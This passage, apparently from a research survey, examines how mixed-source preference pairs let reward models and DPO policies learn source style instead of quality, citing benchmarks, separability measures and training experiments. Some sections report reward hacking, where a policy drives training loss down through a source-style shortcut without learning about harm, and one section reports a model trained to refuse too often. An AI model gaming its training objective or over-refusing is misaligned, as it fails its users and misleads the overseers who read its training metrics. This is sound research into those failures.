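The simplest classifier is the one behind Curci and colleagues' measure $\text{Acc}_f$, which looks only for a feature $f$, such as a list, and guesses when the two texts match. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of chosen and rejected texts with the feature. Let $P_{10}$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen text has it, and $P_{01}$ the share in which only the rejected text has it. The classifier's accuracy is

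$$\text{Acc}_f = P_{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - P_{10} - P_{01}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{10} - P_{01}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_c - p_r)$$

The last step holds because pairs in which both responses have the feature add the same amount to $p_c$ and $p_r$. If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the classifier should pick the response without it, so Curci and colleagues give the accuracy as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$.

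When 60 per cent of chosen texts and 30 per cent of rejected ones contain lists, the accuracy is 65 per cent. Curci and colleagues prove the formula for two fixed sources that write independently, but the derivation here doesn't use independence, so the formula also applies to pairs labelled by a judge. When a judge with no preference compared texts from the same two sources, lists appeared in 45 per cent of both the chosen and the rejected texts, which gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. Dropping nine in ten of the pairs that the weaker source won raises the accuracy to 62 per cent.

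A cue can be usable even if it gives an accuracy of only 50 per cent for the whole dataset. Suppose half the prompts are about maths and half are casual chat. The chosen source uses headings in 70 per cent of its maths answers and 20 per cent of its chat answers, while the rejected source uses them in 30 per cent of its maths answers and 60 per cent of its chat answers. Both sources then use headings in 45 per cent of their answers overall. Because a reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, it can learn to favour headings in maths and penalise them in chat, and so identify the chosen response 70 per cent of the time. A builder should therefore calculate the accuracy separately for each subject.

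Accuracy also understates the effect of rare features on the reward. If an emoji appears in 2 per cent of chosen texts and 0.1 per cent of rejected ones, guessing the chosen response from emojis alone is right only 51 per cent of the time. But the odds of an emoji are 20 times as high in the chosen texts, so the best-fitting reward for source-labelled pairs adds 3.0 to any text that contains one, compared with 1.25 for a list.

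### Recognising a source from the whole text

Combining weak cues makes the chosen response easier to identify. Ten independent features, each as common as the lists in the example, would together identify it 91 per cent of the time. Real texts contain thousands of such features, and a neural network can learn them without anyone specifying them in advance.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well a neural network can identify the source of a single text. They gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained the network on 10,000 responses from each. It identified the right model for 97.1 per cent of new responses, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. When the choice was between only two of the models, it was right at least 97 per cent of the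 time for every pair.

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, accuracy ranged from 63 to 86 per cent. Taking both responses from one family, as Geng and colleagues did, therefore reduces the source signal but doesn't eliminate it. When one model wrote all the texts under different sampling settings, accuracy in two-way tests was between 50 and 60 per cent. A classifier trained only to identify sources should therefore do little better than chance on same-source pairs.

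Sun and colleagues also altered the texts in various ways and retrained the classifier each time, to find out where the signal lies:

| Change to the five chat models' texts | Correct source |
|---|---|
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words also put in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
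| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify a response's source, and formatting alone also helps, though less. Removing lists from a preference dataset or matching its responses on length would therefore leave most of the signal in place. Instructing the models to write differently doesn't remove it either. When four smaller models were told to answer in plain text, the classifier still correctly identified the source of 91.4 per cent of their responses.

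The results for paraphrases and summaries suggest that sources also differ in what they include. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to compare responses, it described ChatGPT's as detailed and Claude's as limited to the essentials. Extra detail can make a response better, so a classifier that recognises the source of a summary may be using quality as well as style.

A model can also pick up these traits in training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and could then tell the two copies' outputs apart 98.9 per cent of the time. They trained the copies on example answers rather than preference pairs.

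### Tests that models passed without reading the question

Researchers in natural language processing found a similar problem in datasets written by people. In a language-inference test, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, crowdworkers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

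The crowdworkers had taken shortcuts, often contradicting a premise by adding a word such as "nobody" or "sleeping". They wrote entailed hypotheses by choosing a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", and neutral ones by inventing a purpose or a cause. The best of three systems that read both the premise and the hypothesis scored 86.5 per cent on the whole test set, but only 72.7 per cent on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

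In the story cloze task, a system is given four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. The same person wrote both endings so that differences between authors wouldn't reveal the right one. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) still reached 72.4 per cent accuracy, about two points below the best system of the time, with a linear classifier that was given only the endings. When asked for a wrong ending, people wrote slightly shorter ones, with fewer pronouns and more negative words.

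Each author had in effect become two sources. A dataset builder who asks one model for a good answer and then for a flawed one also creates a mixed-source pair, even though the same model produced both.

When Schwartz and colleagues classified each ending by itself, accuracy fell to 64.5 per cent. Comparing two texts cancels whatever they share, so tests on single texts may understate the cue available to a reward model.

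The equivalent check for preference data is to hide the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that removing the question from reasoning problems hardly changed how reward models ranked the solutions. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that a reward model's scores depend on whether a solution answers the question. The result doesn't prove that the models relied on style, since a reader can spot an arithmetic error without knowing the question.

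### Source differences in reward-model benchmarks

Source style can distort tests of reward models as well as their training. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. Some of its chat items pair a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca-7B, or a response from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with one from a 13-billion-parameter Guanaco model. A reward model that had only learned to recognise strong models could do well on these items. ArmoRM, the top open model at the time, scored 96.9 per cent on the chat section but 76.8 per cent on a harder section, which includes wrong responses designed to look good.

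Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, criticised the benchmark's maths items because the right and wrong solutions look different. Lambert and colleagues' description of the dataset supports this criticism, since it lists all 447 items as human answers paired with faulty ones from a language model. People tend to skip steps, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also notes that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps, so a reward model could score well by preferring short solutions.

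Kim, Kang and colleagues built a replacement called RewardMATH. Each of its 483 problems has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones, which come from 14 different models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others. According to *AceMath* (2024), scores on the original maths items had passed 95 per cent, but most reward models got about 30 per cent or less on RewardMATH.

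Part of this drop comes from the stricter format. A model that beat each wrong solution with probability 0.875, independently of the others, would beat all nine only 30 per cent of the time. The changes in ranking are stronger evidence of a flaw in the old items. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that one small reward model ranked near the top on RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than the model ranked last on RewardBench.

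RewardMATH scores also correlated strongly with the performance of policies optimised against each reward model, while scores on the old items showed almost no correlation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and policy performance among the top reward models.

However, RewardMATH doesn't fully separate source from correctness. *AceMath* describes RewardMATH's correct solutions as rewrites by GPT-4, so a model that learned to recognise those rewrites could pass without checking any mathematics. A follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), recommends minimising all differences between chosen and rejected responses other than correctness, and drawing both from a wide range of models.

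For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write nearly all the responses, both correct and incorrect. For maths and code, they sampled it repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, they prompted it to insert factual errors, which could leave traces like those in the story endings. They then produced each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This let them test every combination of styles, including those in which the incorrect answer is the more elaborate one. On those pairs, leading reward models of 2024 preferred the correct answer only 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly below chance.

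*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) drew responses from 20 models and set one correct answer against three wrong ones. The maths answers are ordinary samples that the researchers checked by hand. In the Focus section, however, the wrong answers are responses to altered prompts, so right and wrong answers are still produced differently. Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model, scored 98.4 per cent on Focus and 77.6 on maths, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 80.5 and 89.8. The trained model may have detected traces of how the wrong answers were produced, though the two models may simply have different strengths.

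Arena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* can be used for a cleaner comparison. It has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, written by four models and checked for correctness, so at least one model must have written eight or more of the responses to each prompt. If that model gave both correct and incorrect responses to a prompt, a researcher can pair a correct one with an incorrect one from the same source.

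### The DCRM score

Separability describes a whole dataset. Huang and Goyal instead score each pair by how large the difference in quality is relative to all the differences between the two texts. They call the score the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM}(y_c, y_r) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

The reward margin $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, according to an existing reward model. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other. $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair therefore scores high only if the chosen response is clearly better than the rejected one and otherwise differs little from it.

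Huang and Goyal trained three small models with DPO on datasets that differed in their sources and labels. The results below are for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Before this training, it had a win rate of 12.6 per cent on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Training pairs | $e_\Delta$ | $p_\Delta$ | $r_\Delta$ | DCRM × 100,000 | Win rate |
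|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both by the Llama model itself | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Both by Gemma | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Both by Mistral | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Gemma and Mistral, judged | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Gemma and Mistral, source-labelled | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

The win rates follow the same order as the scores. Across a larger set of training runs, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in those gains. None of the three components alone correlated as strongly. On two other chat benchmarks, the correlation between average DCRM and the gain was 0.49 (Arena-Hard) and 0.20 (MT-Bench).

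The comparison also favours the same-source datasets, because the researchers built these by sampling five responses to each prompt and pairing the best with the worst, whereas the mixed-source datasets had only one response from each model. When they sampled five responses from Gemma and five from Mistral and chose the cross-source pair with the largest reward margin, the win rate rose from 14.1 to 16.2 per cent, slightly higher than for either model's same-source dataset. In similar comparisons for the other two trained models, the mixed-source result fell between the two same-source ones. Mixing sources in judged pairs therefore did little harm once every dataset was built from several candidates per prompt.

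Huang and Goyal also use DCRM to select pairs. Their best-of-$N^2$ method takes $N$ responses from each of two sources, or $N$ from a single source, and keeps the pair with the highest score. For the mixed Gemma and Mistral pairs, this raised the Llama 2 model's win rate from 14.1 to 16.8 per cent. Selecting by reward margin alone had already raised it to 16.2, so most of the improvement came from having more candidates. The distance terms added more for the other two models, 2.8 and 1.7 points.

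In a test on same-source pairs, dropping the reward margin from the score cut the win rate from 22.4 to 14.8 per cent. Without the margin, the method selects pairs of nearly identical texts, which give the model little to learn from. Dropping only the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0 per cent, so the exact form of the score's denominator matters less than the margin.

DCRM scores each pair separately, so it can't measure whether a difference runs in the same direction throughout the dataset, which matters for source bias. Lists lower the score by the same amount whether they always appear in the chosen text or appear at random in either text, but they teach a preference for lists only in the first case. The judged and source-labelled Gemma and Mistral datasets contain the same texts, so their distances are identical. Their DCRM scores differ only because of the reward margin, which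 is negative wherever a source label is wrong.

One of Huang and Goyal's datasets shows the effect of this blind spot. They labelled Gemma's responses as chosen and a Llama 3 model's as rejected, and these pairs scored higher than the judged Gemma and Mistral pairs (2.08 against 1.13). The model trained on them nevertheless had a slightly lower adjusted win rate (14.0 against 14.1 per cent), and its unadjusted win rate was two points lower. The score also depends on the reward model used to compute it, ArmoRM, so any source style that ArmoRM rewards counts towards quality.

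### Telling a shortcut from a real difference

A dataset can be highly separable without teaching a shortcut, because a good dataset should also be separable. If every chosen answer were correct and every rejected one wrong, a perfect checker would separate them without error. In the earlier example, where the strong source is correct 70 per cent of the time and the weak one 50 per cent, correctness alone identifies the chosen response in 60 per cent of pairs, lists alone in 65 per cent, and both together in 70 per cent. The combined figure isn't enough to work out how much each contributes.

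Limiting the classifier to features that look like style helps, and it can reveal extreme cases. Using 11 formatting features, Curci and colleagues perfectly separated the maths answers of one pair of models. But a formatting feature can still accompany something useful. Gururangan and colleagues faced the same problem when they considered deleting the items that their hypothesis-only classifier had solved. Deleting them would remove valid lessons about language, such as that a dog is an animal. It could also create new artefacts, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

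A better test changes the relationship between source and quality. A researcher trains a reward model on the original dataset, then tests it on pairs for which something other than the source, such as a maths checker, establishes the right answer. Some test pairs should come from a single source, and others should set a right answer from the weak source against a wrong one from the strong source. The table applies this test to the example, assuming that within each source lists are unrelated to correctness. The last column uses the optimal reward for the source-labelled pairs:

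| Test pair | Detects only correctness | Detects only lists | Optimal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong source right, weak source wrong | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| Both by the strong source | 100% | 50% | 76% |
| Both by the weak source | 100% | 50% | 79% |
| Weak source right, strong source wrong | 100% | 35% | 58% |

A reward based only on quality is equally accurate on every row, while one based only on source style falls to chance on same-source pairs and below chance when the sources' roles are reversed. The optimal reward, which uses both, drops by 30 points from the first row to the last. This drop shows how much the reward model relies on the source.

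Rewording the responses is a weaker test. In *rewordbench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that minor changes to the input could push leading reward models well below chance accuracy, which shows that they rely on surface features. But a reward model that passes may still recognise the source, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could identify it even after paraphrasing.

Prompts on which a strong model fails and a weak one succeeds are unusual, so results on reversed pairs need careful interpretation. These prompts may contain trick questions that would confuse any reward model. A researcher can check this by testing same-source pairs on the same prompts. If accuracy is low there too, the prompts are probably the cause. For orca_dpo_pairs, the roughly 2,000 pairs whose labels GPT-4 Turbo reversed could serve as a first set of reversed pairs. In these, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the Llama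 model's answer to one from its own model family, so a bias toward text like its own cannot explain its choices.

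## Evidence that mixed-source pairs teach shortcuts

High separability can reveal a shortcut in a dataset, but only training experiments can show whether a model learns the shortcut and performs worse as a result. Since 2025, several groups have trained the same models on pairs built in different ways, and most found that labelling pairs by source made the models worse. It is harder to show that source style causes the harm, because switching from judged to source-labelled pairs usually changes other things too.

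### Attack success after seven kinds of training

Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. Then they built seven sets of preference pairs from 10,000 prompts in the safety dataset SafeRLHF and ran DPO on each set. They gave every trained model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of replies rated 5.

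| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the label | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's human-preferred response | The model's own | The source | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | The source | 56% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | The source | 50% | 55% |
| Best from a pool of 6 models | Worst from the pool | A reward model | 26% | 28% |
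| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the pool | A reward model | 30% | 22% |
| SafeRLHF's human-preferred response | SafeRLHF's other response | People | 27% | 26% |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | A reward model | 16% | 14% |

Replacing source labels with a judge reduces attack success the most, from an average of 55 per cent to 25 per cent with the two judged pools. The average falls further, to 14 per cent, when the model writes both responses itself. The order is the same for all six models, although for Llama-2-7B the second drop is slightly larger than the first. With only 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the smaller gaps for any one model could be due to chance, but chance is much less likely to explain the same order in all six models.

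The number of sources can't be the main problem, because the pool of eleven models gave much safer results than pairs from two sources. Wang and colleagues, however, present the failure as one of data from multiple models.

The judged sets also differ from the source-labelled ones in more than the label, because the reward model picked the best and worst of several responses, which probably widened the safety gap within each pair. A cleaner test would keep the responses from GPT-4o and the model being trained, and let the reward model choose between them. Wang and colleagues describe this variant, but their results table omits it. The further drop with the model's own responses could also be due to those pairs being on-policy.

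Wrong labels could explain much of the harm even if style plays no role. After the safety fine-tuning, each model presumably refused some harmful requests, and labelling by source marks those refusals as rejected. Suppose GPT-4o refuses 95 per cent of the requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 60 per cent. Both refuse in 57 per cent of pairs, and in each of these DPO makes the model's own refusal less likely in favour of GPT-4o's wording. Refusing still gets a higher reward at the optimum, since the odds of a refusal are 12.7 times as high for GPT-4o, but training may stop well before the policy has learned that.

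A second safety measure in the same experiments counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the listed stock refusal phrases. By this measure, training on the eleven-model pool did at least as well as training on the model's own responses for all six models. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the attack success rate was 12 per cent with the pool and 68 per cent with its own responses. In the paper's sample replies, the pool-trained model refuses with "Sorry, but I can't", while the model trained on its own responses calls the request inappropriate for the platform. Training on the pool probably taught the model the usual wording of a refusal, which is source style, as well as the habit of refusing.

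Wang and colleagues built similar pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found little change in general abilities. Each model's average over five benchmarks varied by at most 2 points between the datasets, though some individual scores changed more. After training on pairs with GPT-4o as the chosen source, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a test of knowledge, compared with 47 per cent after training on the original pairs. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, was 11 points higher. Such tests mostly use multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence of how a model writes.

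### Low loss and the search for the shortcut

The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o supplied the chosen responses, but fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the model being trained wrote both responses. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model improves on the training objective without improving at the task.

DPO gives little weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. If the policy reaches that margin through an easy cue such as GPT-4o's wording, the pairs could lose most of their influence before it has learned anything about harm.

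However, a policy can also reach near-zero loss without changing its behaviour when both responses come from the same model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes DPO on a small set of pairs that the model itself had generated, with a good refusal as the chosen response. The policy learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but its freely written answers did not change.

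Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses in each dataset. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses hardly overlapped. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest at moderate separability. Wang and colleagues suggest that highly separable pairs offer a shortcut, while pairs that are very hard to separate provide a safety signal that is too weak or inconsistent. But the datasets also differ in their sources and labeling methods, so we can't conclude from this pattern that moderate separability itself makes models safer.

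The researchers then looked for the shortcut, using the pairs that set SafeRLHF's human-preferred responses against the model's own. Attack success with these pairs was 51 per cent, which matches the figure for Llama-2-7B. It was 49 per cent after they matched the average length of the chosen and rejected responses, 60 per cent after they removed formatting such as list markers and speaker labels, and 53 per cent when they kept only pairs that GPT-4 had rated equally relevant to the prompt. Given the size of the test, none of these three figures is clearly different from 51 per cent.

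This is evidence against simple explanations in which length or layout causes the harm. A shortcut based on many small cues is still possible, since Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the source of 95 per cent of texts even after they had removed punctuation and formatting. But the result isn't evidence for such a shortcut either. Wang and colleagues don't report how separable the chosen and rejected responses remained after each change, so it is unclear whether the changes removed much of the source signal.

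### The same texts with different labels

Huang and Goyal's experiment with Gemma and Mistral isolates the effect of the label, because the judged and source-labelled versions differ only in the roughly 30 per cent of pairs where the reward model preferred Mistral's response. The Llama 2 model's length-adjusted win rate was only slightly lower with source labels, but other measures show a wider gap:

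| Llama 2 model, 7 billion parameters | Before DPO | Judged pairs | Source-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat), unadjusted win rate | 10.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Arena-Hard (chat), win rate | 8.9% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths), accuracy | 23.3% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| MixEval-Hard (mixed tasks), score | 24.6 | 25.7 | 20.6 |

Training with source labels made this model worse on all four measures. Results for the other two models mostly agree. A small Gemma model, trained on pairs from Llama 3 and Mistral, had an adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 22.4 per cent with judged labels and 16.8 per cent with source labels, although its unadjusted rate was one percentage point higher with source labels. A small Llama 3.2 model had an adjusted rate of 20.0 per cent with judged labels. Its rate with source labels is 10.3 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 17.8 per cent in the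 other. On Arena-Hard, that model did slightly better with source labels.

The trained model's text also shows that it learned source style. Huang and Goyal compared how often the Llama 2 model used each token before and after training on the source-labelled pairs. Five of the ten largest increases were in emoji tokens, and most of the rest were in marks for bold text and bullets. The same kinds of token were much more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

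They then had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between two responses and, where it made sense, say which response was better on each. In the training data, 40 per cent of the differences in judged pairs were improvements in a relevant quality such as correctness, compared with 36 per cent in source-labelled pairs. When GPT-4o-mini compared the Llama 2 model's answers before and after training, the figures were 29 per cent for training on judged pairs and 19 per cent for source-labelled pairs. The gap therefore grew from 4 percentage points in the data to 10 in the model's answers, as expected if source labels push every stylistic difference in the same direction.

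Huang and Goyal found a shortcut in a smaller experiment on mathematics. They used human solutions to GSM8K problems as chosen responses and Llama 2's own solutions as rejected ones. The human solutions contained more digits. After DPO, the model also wrote more digits, often in repetitive and nonsensical calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9 to 18.2 per cent.

The Gemma and Mistral comparison still can't separate the effect of style from that of ordinary label errors. If the reward model is right, about 30 per cent of the source labels are wrong, and that many errors would weaken training even if they had nothing to do with the source. Reversing 30 per cent of the judged labels at random would have been a useful control, but Huang and Goyal did not include it. If source labels did more harm than these random errors, the extra harm would come from the errors consistently favouring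 the same source.

### One pair of generators against a judged pool

Curci and colleagues compared labelling responses by their source with using a judge to rank a pool of responses, across a wider range of models. They started from a dataset built for OLMo2-1B, a small open model, in which a language-model judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from two models in the same family, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. Geng and colleagues had used the same rule instead of a judge, hypothesizing that a difference in quality between two responses is enough to train on.

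OLMo2-1B gained an average of 4.80 points over four benchmarks when trained on the judged pool, but lost an average of 0.14 points across five single pairs of generators. Curci and colleagues also trained six models that the dataset was not designed for, and all six did better with the pool than with responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. On average, they gained 2.2 points from the pool and lost 0.4 from the Qwen3 pair.

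They trained four of the six models on all five generator pairs. The last column below averages the results for those four over seven benchmarks:

| Source of responses (chosen, rejected) | Chosen response longer | Change for OLMo2-1B | Average change for four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pool | 55% | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | +0.7 | +0.1 |
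| Gemma2-27B, Gemma2-9B | 87% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo2-7B, OLMo2-1B | 48% | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo2-32B, OLMo2-1B | 44% | −0.4 | +1.0 |

Length is an obvious cue in the Qwen and Gemma pairs. The median chosen response was between 510 and 723 characters longer than the rejected one, compared with 64 characters in the pool. But the OLMo2 pairs had almost no length bias and still gave much worse results than the pool. For OLMo2-1B they gave worse results than the Qwen pairs, while for the other four models the OLMo2-32B pair was the best of the five. Length therefore explains little of the shortfall, perhaps partly because the training loss was normalised for length.

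To look for other cues, Curci and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 11 formatting features of maths answers, such as bold text, boxed answers and numbered lists. These features perfectly separated the answers of one pair of models, which had been picked as an extreme case, giving an AUROC of 100 per cent. For one of the OLMo2 pairs the AUROC was 83 per cent, meaning that a chosen response drawn at random scored higher than a rejected one drawn at random 83 per cent of the time.

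Some of these marks may belong to the required answer format. Curci and colleagues argue that a required mark would appear in both responses and so wouldn't help to separate them, but this is true only if both models follow the instructions. If the smaller model often leaves out a mark that the prompt requires, the mark separates the two models and is also a sign of a better answer.

Curci and colleagues also draw evidence from the training runs. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response, was about 27 per cent higher with single pairs than with the pool. They argue that the extra accuracy must come from cues unrelated to quality, because the prompts and the underlying difference in quality are the same in both cases.

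Noise in the judge's labels could produce this gap by itself. If a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins only 73 per cent of the time, and a perfect reward model would fail to predict the other 27 per cent. Source labels contain no such noise, so a reward based on the source can predict all of them. It would be more informative to compare reward accuracy on the single pairs with how often the larger model wrote the better answer. If the larger model did so in 80 per cent of pairs and reward accuracy was 95 per cent, the policy must have used something besides quality.

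Curci and colleagues also tried much lower learning rates for single pairs than for the pool, because the highest rate they used for the pool often damaged models trained on single pairs. They regard this sensitivity as further evidence that single pairs distort training. But at the lower rates, a result near zero could mean that training barely changed the policy. The benchmark results are therefore weaker evidence about what a policy learns from single pairs, though they still show that single pairs produced little improvement at any rate tried.

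### Using more generators

Curci and colleagues predict that a larger pool of generators should weaken the shortcut. A single feature helps to guess the label only if its frequency differs between chosen and rejected responses across the whole dataset. Varying the sources can even out such differences. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen source uses lists in 60 per cent of its responses and the rejected source in 30 per cent, and that in the other half the figures are reversed. The differences cancel, so guessing the label from lists is 50 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for a single pair of sources. If stronger models use more lists in general, the differences don't cancel, however large the pool. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

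They tested the prediction without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores, drew responses from two different tiers for each prompt, and labelled the higher tier's response as chosen. In another version, they mixed seven of the generators from the earlier single pairs, again without a judge. The table gives the average change in points:

| Trained model | Average of single pairs | Seven generators | Nine generators | Judged pool |
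|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

On average, using nine generators closed 28 per cent of the gap between the single pairs and the judged pool, and using seven closed 11 per cent. The seven-generator version is the better test of mixing itself because it adds no new models. Most of the gains were in instruction following, and they sometimes came with lower scores on other tasks. With nine generators, Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on an instruction-following benchmark but lost 3.1 on GSM8K.

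The source still determines every label in both versions. With nine generators, a reward of 2 for any response in the style of a top-tier model, 1 for the middle tier and 0 for the bottom tier orders every pair correctly. A policy has to recognise nine styles to learn this reward, which may be why the larger set helped. Mixing made the shortcut harder to learn but did not remove it, and most of the gap to the judged pool remained. The pool differs from the nine-generator set in its responses as well as its labels, so the judge's labels may not explain all of the remaining gap. Even so, the result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that judged labels mattered more than the number of sources.

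Curci and colleagues accept that only a direct intervention on the style features would establish them as the cause. They consider this impractical for such a varied dataset because the relevant features differ between subjects and nobody can list them in advance. Instead, they offer the result with nine generators as an indirect test.

### When a strong model's responses helped

Some mixed-source pairs do improve safety. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes DPO training of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with refusals by Google's Gemini as chosen responses and the model's own harmful outputs as rejected ones. When the researchers left every prompt about Native Americans out of the training data, the share of attacks the model resisted on about 2,000 of those prompts rose from 32 to 73 per cent. When they instead left out one type of attack, resistance to that type rose from 6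 to 39 per cent.

These pairs resemble the ones in which Wang and colleagues paired GPT-4o's responses with the model's own, except that here every chosen response was a refusal and every rejected one was harmful, so no good refusal was labeled as rejected. The result suggests that wrong labels caused at least part of the harm in the earlier experiment. The model may still have learned the shortcut, because a model that had only learned to imitate Gemini's refusals would also resist more attacks.

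The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares chosen refusals written by people with ones written by the small language model being trained. In both cases, the rejected response was the model's own ordinary answer. Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. These side effects did not appear when the model wrote the refusals itself, under an instruction to refuse. The chosen response was a refusal either way, so its source seems to have mattered. The report attributes the side effects to the human refusals' low probability under the model, an explanation that concerns off-policy text and need not involve a shortcut.

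On reasoning tasks, differences between sources can be useful. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that DPO on pairs of responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Selecting those pairs still requires some judging of the responses, whether by a person or an automated method.

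*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on the rejected ones. This alternative explanation doesn't account for Huang and Goyal's comparison very well. Judging the pairs did improve the chosen responses by their reward model's scores, but only by replacing them with Mistral's responses for about 30 per cent of the prompts. The explanation also doesn't show why GPT-4o's responses led to worse safety than a 7-billion-parameter model's own.

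### Judges can pass on source effects too

Using a judge to label the pairs only partly solves the problem, because the reward model learns any bias the judge has toward one source. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to score text from the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do.

Even when a judge has no such bias, the sources may differ so much in quality that their identity predicts most of the labels. *IsoVRBench* (2026) examines datasets in which people compared AI-generated videos. A predictor that used only the identity of the generator behind each clip matched between 74 and 78 per cent of the human labels, more than VideoReward, a reward model trained to judge the videos.

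*Style over Substance* (2026) reports a similar result for written descriptions of emotions. A predictor given only the name of the model that wrote each description scored 65.5 on the paper's measure of agreement with the preference labels, while a language model fine-tuned to read the descriptions scored 66.5. Shuffling the source names reduced the predictor's score to 47.3. A reward model could therefore do well on these labels by learning to recognise sources, though part of what it learned would be real differences in quality.

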